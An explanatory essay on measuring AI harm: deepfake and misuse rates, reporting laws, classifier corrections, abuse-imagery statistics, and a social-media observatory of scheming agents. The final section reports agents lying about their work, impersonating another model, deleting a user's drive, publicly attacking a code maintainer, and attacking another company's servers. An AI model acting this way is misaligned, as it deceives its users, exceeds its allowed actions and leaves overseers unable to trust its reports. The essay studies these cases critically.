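No authority counts deepfakes, which are images, videos and recordings in which AI imitates a real person. Early in 2026 an editor of the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that fraud using deepfakes was now "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, whose own group includes the database's founder, tell this story as a warning because they think such declarations need a better basis.

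The researchers had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and needed something to divide them by. They added up the *stars* of eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users star a project they like or want to find again. Because software goes out of date, the researchers halved a star's value every 24 months. They then scaled the total to run from 10 to 100, and used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to allow for publicity. With these figures, they used a statistical model to estimate how many incidents to expect each month, and studied how far the actual number differed from the estimate.

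The difference jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its average for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm became endemic then, a year before the raw counts surged. They found a lasting shift even when they made the stars lose value faster or changed several other settings, although its date moved by up to six months.

A finer breakdown of the same data is harder to believe. From January 2023 to January 2025 there were 6.7 incidents a month, and the adjusted figure was well above average. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 a month, the most in the record, yet the adjusted figure fell almost exactly to average because the programs had gained so many more stars. That puts these eight months in the "rare and mitigated" phase of the six-phase scale. Abraham and colleagues urge caution about this period and leave open whether deepfakes had really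 become less risky or the denominator had just grown faster than the incidents.

The denominator is more likely to be the problem. A GitHub star shows that someone was interested in a program on one day, but not whether they ran it or how many videos they made with it. Stars also leave out deepfakes made with commercial products, such as Grok's sexualised images. And a burst of news about deepfakes may send curious programmers to GitHub while prompting more reports to the database.

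An index that runs from 10 to 100 can grow at most tenfold in eight years, even if the use of deepfakes grew much more. The model also includes terms for time and time squared, so it predicts that incidents will multiply along a curve. If deepfake fraud grew exactly along that curve, the adjusted figure would stay at zero even as the number of victims rose sharply. Stars are reasonable evidence of when deepfake tools became easy to find, but they don't measure how much people use those tools, as miles measure how much people drive.

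Abraham and colleagues also tried to forecast deepfake incidents for the following year. Three standard methods, all using the same counts, gave 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. So it isn't clear from the record whether the problem is fading, stable or still growing.

### An index of incidents and use

The most ambitious attempt at a rate for general-purpose AI comes from the insurance industry, which needs one to price policies. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. They accepted that the public data couldn't provide one, so they compared how fast incidents and use grew between 2023 and 2025.

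Their incident index averages four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI
- OpenAI's figures on content it received complaints about, acted against or reported to the authorities
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on content it reported to the authorities
- lawsuits about generative AI

The usage index averages the number of people who use ChatGPT and Gemini, the messages sent to ChatGPT, the tokens that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending given double weight. Each series uses its own 2023 value as the baseline where the data allow. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index was 19.26 times. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80 per cent.

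The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that left out one or two of the series. This shows that the decline doesn't depend on any one source, but not that the sources measure harm. Anthropic may prevent harm by banning an account, and a company that improves its detection will ban more accounts even if its users behave no worse. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, such as a Toronto newspaper's case against OpenAI, which would probably exist however safely people used the product.

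The size of the fall depends heavily on which figures are compared. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so that ratio fell by 91 per cent. Only one comparison takes both figures from a single company, and it is the closest of these to a proper rate. Between 2024 and 2025 OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent. That comparison covers one year instead of two, and better detection may hide a larger improvement.

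Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend, that the incident index is a weak measure of what they want to know, and that several series have no data for 2023. They also suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of the harm, because the failures of a familiar technology attract less coverage. This is the most serious problem, because a decline in the share of harm reported can lower the index even if the technology is no safer.

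A falling ratio would also not show how bad the worst incidents are. Trout and colleagues think these are becoming more serious, and contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer could see claims per use fall by 80 per cent and still lose more money if a few of the remaining claims were large enough.

Many of the paper's authors have a stake in the answer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and his co-authors include McGregor and employees of insurers, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a note, the listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim. Insurers who want to sell cover for AI, and developers whose customers want to buy it, would both like AI to look increasingly insurable. But the paper also warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure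 because their abilities are growing faster than their reliability, so it isn't simply promoting AI insurance. The weakness of the data is a better reason for doubt than where the authors work.

### What compulsory reporting would add

California's collision record is much better than the press record because the law specifies what must be reported. Legislators have begun to require reports about AI more generally, but they define reportable incidents far more narrowly. Sidhu and colleagues set out the main definitions.

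| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights, without authorisation, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

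New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier draft would have tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the duties on high-risk AI systems now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the accompanying reports will presumably be delayed too.

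The laws should reveal some incidents that would never reach a newspaper. Under California's law, a model that deceives its developer inside the company's own systems can count as an incident even if nobody has been hurt, and no outside victim would call a journalist about it. Companies will also have to apply one definition to all their products, which journalists don't do.

However, the definitions are too narrow to produce a rate. If an agent broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody, the incident might meet none of California's four conditions. The Institute for Law & AI worries, for example, that the Hugging Face attack could go unreported. Ordinary scams will mostly fall outside the definitions too, and in many of them nobody knows which company's model the scammer used. That leaves a handful of extreme events a year, and counts that small vary largely by chance. If California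 received four reports one year and two the next, nobody could tell whether anything had improved, because the usual 95 per cent range around a count of two is about 0.2 to 7.2, which includes four.

None of the duties that Sidhu and colleagues describe includes reporting how much people use the system. California's rules for driverless cars require reports of both collisions and miles, and the miles make the collisions comparable from year to year. An AI law could similarly require each developer to report its yearly number of users, conversations and hours of agent operation, broken down by the kind of work. These units would all be imperfect, but they would measure use much better than GitHub stars do.

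Legislators would also have to define a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because when one model harms many people, or the same failure recurs in many products, the harm could be counted as one incident or thousands. The Grok images could be entered in a database as one incident or as several thousand an hour. Either rule would work if everyone applied it for years, but changing the rule partway through a series would look like a change in safety.

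Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automatic monitors caught the rest. Those incidents were faults in services that engineers watch closely, but monitors may never detect that a person is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, studied 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

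### When reporting costs more than silence

A reporting law affects whether companies disclose failures as well as how careful they are. Suppose a company discovers a failure that nobody outside knows about. It expects that telling the regulator would cost 2 million dollars in legal costs and lost customers. If it says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out and it is fined 10 million. The expected cost of silence is 1 million dollars, so a company that cares only about money stays quiet. The regulator could make reporting less expensive than silence by raising the fine above 20 million, more than doubling the chance of discovery, or cutting the cost of a report to less than 1 million.

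Suppose that 100 incidents happen in a year and companies report 80 of them. The government then introduces heavy fines for the incidents themselves. Companies take more care, and only 90 incidents happen the next year, but companies report only 40 per cent of them, or 36. The official count has fallen by 55 per cent, while the true number has fallen by 10 per cent. A minister could announce a great success even though the regulator would know about a smaller share of incidents than before.

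A new duty to report can instead raise the count without any rise in incidents. When the law takes effect, companies begin reporting incidents they used to keep to themselves, so the first year looks like a sudden deterioration. Comparisons make more sense if they start with the second or third year.

Companies can also avoid learning about incidents. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more violations than one that doesn't, as Trout and colleagues observe of the moderation figures. If customers or regulators then rank companies by number of incidents, the careful developer comes last. The easiest way for it to improve its position is to search less, and no inspector could prove that it had concealed anything.

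Several proposals for AI would protect those who report their own mistakes, as aviation does. Abraham and colleagues suggest protection from liability, or credit with regulators, for companies that disclose near misses. Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity should increase reporting, but it makes any one company's incident rate harder to calculate. A regulator might therefore need a confidential system for learning from incidents and a compulsory one, with checks on the reports, for comparing companies.

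It could also use the press databases to estimate how many incidents the companies leave out. Abraham and colleagues recommend comparing companies' reports with independent databases, and this could be done with a simple method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year, journalists independently find 40 that fit the same legal definition, and 24 are on both lists. The companies reported 24 of the journalists' 40, or 60 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 60 reports imply about 100 incidents in total. Dividing that total by the amount of use would give a rate adjusted for the share of incidents reported, which most of the figures above leave to guesswork.

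The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful, because a death is likely to reach both the newspapers and the regulator, and a company that expects press coverage has a strong reason to report first. The lists would then overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate of 100 would be too low. The estimate would also miss any harm that had no chance of reaching either list, such as a fraud whose victim never learned that the voice on the telephone was synthetic.

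## Whether the prevalence of misuse can be estimated

Someone who never learns that the voice on the telephone was synthetic can't report it as a harm from AI. But if the fraudster wrote the script with a commercial chatbot, the developer may have a record of the conversation. Developers could therefore estimate the *prevalence* of misuse, the share of all uses or users that involve it in a given period, without relying on victims' reports. Outsiders don't have those records, so they have to infer prevalence from what happened to victims.

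### Finding rare misuse in the logs

The simplest method is to have people read a random sample of conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, reviewers who read 10,000 conversations would find one case on average and have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. To get within about 20 per cent of the true figure, they would need roughly 100 cases, which means reading about a million conversations.

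Developers use a *classifier* to detect misuse. This is a program that labels each conversation automatically, and it is often a language model itself. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real misuse that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. Suppose that 100 in a million conversations involve misuse, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. It flags 90 of the real cases and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. The flagged share is then about 1,090 in a million, nearly 11 times the true prevalence, and about eleven out of twelve flags are mistakes.

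Statisticians can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates. The flagged share, f, combines the real cases that the classifier catches with the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If p is the true prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

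p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00009 / 0.899, which is 1 in 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that act as judges, and shows that the uncorrected share is too high for rare behaviour and too low for common behaviour. For the classifier in the example, the uncorrected share changes from too high to too low when about 1 per cent of conversations involve misuse.

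The correction requires a very precise estimate of the false-flag rate. The table below keeps the true prevalence at 1 in 10,000 and assumes the analyst believes the false-flag rate is 0.1 per cent.

| Actual false-flag rate | Flags per million conversations | Analyst's corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 590 | below zero |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 2,090 | 12 in 10,000 |

If the classifier really flags 0.2 per cent of harmless conversations, the estimate is about twelve times too high. The analyst could not tell this from the flags, because a real surge in misuse could also produce 2,090 flags in a million conversations. An error in the other direction is at least obvious when it gives a prevalence below zero, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out is meaningless.

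Developers can measure the false-flag rate by running the classifier on conversations that people have already labelled. Lee and colleagues find that when the sample of unlabelled conversations is huge, all the remaining uncertainty in the final estimate comes from the labelled set. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled items are enough to narrow the estimate to a range 10 percentage points wide. That may be precise enough for grading a chatbot's answers, but not for measuring a behaviour found in 0.01 per cent of conversations. To get within 50 per cent of the true figure, the developer in the example would need people to label about 1.9 million harmless conversations, which is more work than reading a random sample.

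Having people read the conversations that the classifier flags takes far less work. Reviewers who read all 1,090 will find the 90 real cases and can discard the false flags. They still have to look for cases that the classifier missed. Suppose they read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no misuse. By the earlier rule of dividing three by the number of trials, up to 0.03 per cent of the unflagged conversations could still involve misuse, or about 300 in the million. The true number is then between 90 and about 390. This range is wide, but estimating it takes only about 11,000 readings, and it is much better than an error of unknown size.

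Epidemiologists had the same problem in 2020, when researchers tested residents of Santa Clara County in California for coronavirus antibodies. Their revised estimate was that 1.2 per cent had been infected, or 2.8 per cent after weighting the sample to match the county's population. Reanalyses ranged from 0 to 3.21 per cent, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. The test's plausible false-positive rate was between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent, so at the upper end false positives alone could have produced a result of that size. An infection rate of 1 per cent would still be a hundred times the prevalence of misuse in the example.

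A classifier that misses most cases can instead make misuse look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that judged the work of AI agents handling transactions. The judge recognised about a fifth of the patterns of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The standard correction adjusts the number of flags, so it couldn't help with that batch. If a developer reports almost no misuse, outsiders can learn little from the figure unless they know how much misuse its classifier would catch.

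People who misuse a product try to hide it. For example, a classifier that reads single conversations may miss a phishing campaign that an attacker has split into harmless-looking requests. The developer can measure the classifier's sensitivity only on the kinds of misuse it already knows about, so the published figure would probably overstate how often the classifier catches the most careful attackers.

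### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives some prevalence figures. They concern users in distress, not misuse, but the method and its difficulties are the same. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two shares in the table into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The third number comes from the same calculation.

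| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The shares of users and messages don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the user share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

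A weekly share also can't be converted into a yearly one. The yearly total is 560,000 if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they are different people each week. The actual total must be somewhere in that range, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would narrow it.

OpenAI acknowledges the rare-event problem. It has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also warns that the shares it reports are its best current estimates and may change materially. But it doesn't give a range for them or report the system's sensitivity or specificity, and it doesn't say whether it corrected the shares for false positives and missed cases. If the 0.07 per cent is an uncorrected share, and the system catches 90 per cent of real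 cases but wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of other users, the corrected figure would be about 180,000 people a week instead of 560,000.

Even an exact share wouldn't show how much harm ChatGPT does. Some of its users would still be suicidal or manic if it didn't exist, and some may have found help through it. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow them over time.

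OpenAI's claim of improvement is easier to support than the prevalence figures. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses that broke its guidelines by 65 per cent in difficult conversations about mental health. If the grading system wrongly marks a fixed share of good responses as violations, those mistakes remain after the update, so a 65 per cent fall means they made up at most 35 per cent of the original total. However, OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and graded the model against them. Clinicians it recruited found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Because their labels are the closest thing to a correct answer, some of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect classifier.

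OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and accounts they have closed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AI Incident Database's survey of its new entries, includes one such disclosure by Anthropic. Anthropic said that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to copy Claude's abilities at scale.

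Reports like this prove that a kind of misuse happens and help other companies recognise it. They can't be used to estimate prevalence, because investigators follow leads instead of drawing a random sample, and the number of accounts they close depends partly on their effort. Counting accounts is also a poor way to measure organised misuse, because one group may run thousands of accounts and a banned user can open another the same day.

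Social media companies have an easier version of the task. Meta, for example, has people label a sample of Facebook views to estimate what share go to posts that break a particular rule. Outsiders can look at public posts and argue about whether they break the rule, although only Meta knows how often people saw each one. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can't check either the labels or the totals without the developer's help.

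Developers could make their figures easier to judge without releasing any conversations. They could publish their definition of misuse, the sample size, the number of flags, how many flags people reviewed and how many they confirmed, and how many unflagged conversations they checked. Outsiders could then repeat the arithmetic and see how wide the range of the estimate should be, but they couldn't tell whether the developers had reported the counts honestly.

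### Abuse imagery and the people who find it

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its analysts decide whether each image is AI-generated, which they can do without any developer's consent. The material they count is already a harm. The table combines figures from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 figures for all files and for still images come from subtraction.

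| AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained it | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down about a third |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up about 260-fold |

The 14 per cent is the charity's own figure, from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). A campaigner could truthfully say that AI abuse videos had risen 260-fold, and an AI company could truthfully say that AI abuse images had fallen by a third. The number of still images then rose again. In the first half of 2026 analysts found 6,310, which is 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, reports Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. (Pandey gives a slightly lower 2025 total than the charity does, 4,512, but the difference barely affects the comparison.)

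The IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) quotes the charity calling its material only "a partial view", with the full amount likely to be much greater. The rise in videos is so large that a change in search habits is unlikely to explain all of it, and analysts also saw new video models become popular with offenders. A change of 14 per cent, or even a third, could more easily come from a change in where analysts looked.

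AI-generated abuse images are getting harder to identify. Analysts used to recognise them by their over-polished look, but many are now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. In 2025 the charity recorded 449,298 abuse images and classed 1 per cent of them as AI-generated. If one in a hundred of the others was also AI-generated, the real number of AI images would be nearly twice as high. As the models improve, the count could therefore fall because analysts recognise fewer of the images.

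A broad definition of AI's role can make counts of misuse misleading, as American figures show. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation from companies and the public, counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The count covers files, chats and other activity in which AI was connected to the exploitation in some way, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none contained anything investigators could act on.

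Amazon had been scanning data it collected to train AI models. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 all concerned known abuse images of real victims, none of them AI-generated. Amazon also says it deliberately set its scan to flag too much, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives (spokesperson quoted in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). A little over 7,000 of NCMEC's 1.5 million reports, about 0.5 per cent, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI abuse imagery. Another 30,000 or more concerned users who had tried to generate it from something they uploaded.

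Even a perfect count of AI images wouldn't show what would have happened without AI. When someone makes a sexual image from an ordinary photograph of a child, the image often wouldn't have existed without the software, because editing a photograph by hand takes skill. Other images rework existing abuse photographs, which adds to an earlier injury. And some people who collect AI images might otherwise have collected abuse photographs. An image adds one to the count in all three cases, although AI's contribution to the harm is very different.

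### Asking the victims

Some victims can report misuse themselves. British children can use a helpline called Report Remove when a nude or sexual image of them appears online, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they believe it is fake. In 2025, 397 reports included at least one image that the child believed was fake, and in the first half of 2026, 420 did, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). "Fake" here includes images edited without AI. Children can probably tell whether a picture of themselves is real, but they are much less able to tell what software made it.

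Few victims contact a helpline, so a survey comes closer to the true prevalence. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol. At least 1.2 million children in those countries said that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries this was 1 child in 25. The figure has a proper denominator, the number of children, and it doesn't depend on what a company or a journalist noticed.

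Surveys have false positives too, because some respondents misunderstand a question or answer carelessly. If 1 per cent of unaffected children wrongly say yes, a true rate of 4 per cent appears as about 5 per cent, which hardly changes the conclusion, but a true rate of 0.1 per cent appears as 1.1 per cent. Surveys are therefore useful for measuring common harms but not rare ones. They also miss children who never learn that an image of them exists.

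### Fraud

Fraud losses have a better unit than abuse images because money can be added up across victims and countries. Police and regulators already record these losses, but someone has to decide which ones involved AI. A victim who paid after watching a celebrity recommend an investment may not know, as the fraudster would, whether the video was synthetic, dubbed or edited from a real interview.

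Press reports can't show how common misuse is, because the number collected depends partly on where people search. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Atherton puts 22 of them in the largest group, scams and consumer fraud that used synthetic media. Several of these happened in 2023 or 2024 and entered the database because he had been searching news from south-eastern Europe. The entries still show how the scams work. In one, a fake Elton John reportedly persuaded a man in Ohio to authorise $20,000 in charges.

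Knowing which scams used AI wouldn't settle how much damage AI did. Suppose, as an invented example, that people lose 100 million dollars a year to fake celebrity endorsements. After deepfakes become common they lose 150 million, of which 60 million involves AI video. Total losses rose by only 50 million because some fraudsters who now use AI would have cheated the same people with a doctored photograph. If losses were already growing and would have reached 130 million without deepfakes, AI added 20 million. Investigators can work out the 60 million by examining cases, but the 20 million depends on an estimate of what losses would have been without deepfakes, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

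### Models that leave no central log

All the methods based on logs work only when a company runs the model. Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download, and people who run such a model on their own computers send no requests to the developer. Nobody has a list of all the conversations or images produced this way, so neither the amount of misuse nor the total amount of use is known.

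This gap probably matters most for the worst misuse. According to the IWF, developers released several open-source video models in 2025, and they immediately became popular with offenders. People can also adapt an open model to their purposes with a small set of pictures, and they have no account that the developer could close. A company could therefore block abuse so well that its prevalence on the company's own service fell towards zero, while the same users carried on elsewhere.

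Some use of open models leaves records, because many people use them through cloud services or apps whose operators have logs even if the original developer doesn't. IWF found websites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children, which members of the public had reached through advertisements on mainstream social media. The operators of such sites have no reason to publish their figures, but an authority could seize their records or require the advertising platforms to hand over theirs. It would still have no count of what people do on their own machines. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, like the GitHub stars that researchers used for deepfakes, since one download may serve one student or thousands of customers.

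### Prevalence and the six conditions

Shares of users or conversations are not a common unit across companies, because each company defines the behaviour it counts. OpenAI also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones, a warning that the operator of a methane satellite would not normally need to give.

Misuse is easier to trace through a developer's logs than through victims' reports, because the developer knows which account sent a request, whereas victims often can't name the model that harmed them. The developer also knows how many requests there were in total, but its logs cover only its own service. Logs can help a developer detect fraud before it happens, because a request for a fraudulent script comes before the fraud. Victims' reports arrive afterwards, although they can still provide warning of later cases.

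Estimates from victim hotlines and surveys are much more independent, since they don't need a developer's permission. They are also directly linked to damage, whereas a flagged request is only an attempt, and a phishing email that nobody opens does no harm. But prevalence, like an incident rate, gives every case the same weight, so a single conversation that helped somebody build a weapon would barely change it.

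Neither route meets all six conditions, but each can be used to check the other where they overlap. If a developer reports that attempts to make abuse images with its product have halved, while hotlines trace twice as many images to that product, the developer's classifier is probably missing more attempts than it used to. This check would need a reliable way to tell which product made an image, such as a hidden mark that survives copying, and it would work only for products whose makers add such a mark.

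## What outsiders can observe without the developer's consent

Hotlines and surveys don't need the developer's help because victims can describe what happened to them. When an AI agent ignores an instruction or lies about its work, the person using it is usually the first to see it, and some users post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) set out to collect those posts in *Scheming in the wild*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London. CLTR now keeps a running count called the Loss of Control Observatory. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, funded the work.

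For AI behaviour, the observatory is probably the closest equivalent to a methane satellite, because it covers every company's models without needing any developer's consent.

### From 3.39 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for messages posted between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or shock, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They required an image or link because they wanted transcripts of what the system wrote.

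| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening | 183,420 |
| Credible reports, with a score of at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

A cheap language model first screened the posts, with instructions to let borderline ones through. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text in the images and scored each post. It was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Software merged posts that described the same event, and the researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They left out reports that seemed to come from experiments.

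Claude once wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. Another agent failed to start the more powerful model its user wanted and pretended to be that model for seven hours. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs, after the user asked it to clear a cache.

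Shaffer Shane and colleagues also count "scheming-related" incidents, which may involve concealment without a conflicting goal or a conflicting goal without concealment, so not all the incidents they count are scheming in the full sense. They accept that some of the worst damage, such as deleted databases, may have happened because an agent misunderstood its instructions. They found no catastrophic incident, and most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse.

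### What the score measures

The score runs from 0 to 9 and mainly rates how strong and credible the evidence of misbehaviour is. The model scored harm separately.

| Score | What the evidence shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A transcript that looks more like scheming-related behaviour than an innocent mistake, but is partial, minor or open to doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
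| 7 | Verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

The only incident with a score of 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used programming library. An AI agent proposed a change to its code, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

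About three-quarters of the 698 incidents have the lowest qualifying score, and raising the minimum score to 6 would leave 182. The count could therefore change a great deal if the model scored borderline posts slightly higher or lower, even if agents behaved as before.

To check the scoring, two expert reviewers and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap matters nine times as much as a one-point gap. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the reviewers' combined score, at 0.77.

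This doesn't show that the model judged better than a person. The average of two people's scores is less erratic than either person's scores, so it is easier to match. The researchers also used these 52 posts to choose among the models, which favours any model that happened to do well on them.

The sample is also far too small to measure false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 895 of the 183,420 screened posts, or about 0.5 per cent. Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, it could still be wrongly accepting almost 6 per cent of irrelevant posts, by the rule of dividing three by the number of trials. That is about twelve times the share it accepted in total. Reading a few hundred of the 895, chosen at random, would show roughly what share of them are false alarms.

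Some of the posts may also be fake. A link to a shared chat opens on the AI company's site, so it is hard to forge, but anyone can doctor a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but a cluster of them is worth investigating.

### A count that halved and doubled

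Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were just talking more about scheming, the researchers also tracked the posts that passed the first screening. These rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

CLTR published newer figures in August 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

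| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The last two periods overlap by more than three weeks. The rate previously peaked at 10.5 incidents a day in March, halved by June, and then doubled within two months. By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents in total.

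Chance doesn't explain swings this large. If incidents arrived independently at a steady average of 158 a month, monthly counts would usually fall within about 25 of that. Something must have changed, though not necessarily the agents' behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that more capable models, wider use of agents, new reporting habits or a greater tendency to scheme could each have contributed to the earlier rise.

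The fall in the count from March to June more likely came from better-behaved products, or from users who no longer thought such behaviour worth a post, than from developers halving their use of agents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave people a reason to watch for misbehaving agents. If users who saw an agent misbehave were twice as likely to post a screenshot in July as in June, the count would double even if the agents behaved the same. Comparing the number of incidents with the amount of general discussion would correct for some of this, but not if the news also made people more careful to attach evidence.

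Most of the people who posted the 2026 incidents were software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Developers give agents access to files and databases, and they know how to read what the agent did. In a hospital or a council office, the same behaviour might be mistaken for a computer fault. Many developers can't post transcripts because their employers' work is confidential. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but they can't say by how much without the AI companies' own monitoring data. They also don't know in how many interactions a model could have schemed, so they can't calculate a rate.

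The count also has a bias that more users and platforms wouldn't fix. A user can post about a lie only after noticing it, and many of the observatory's examples end with the agent admitting what it had done. If agents became better at deceiving people, the count could fall.

The series is still good evidence that agents do these things in ordinary use, which laboratory tests alone couldn't establish. If a sudden jump comes mostly from one product, investigators would also know where to look. But the series can't show whether agents in general behaved better in June than in March.

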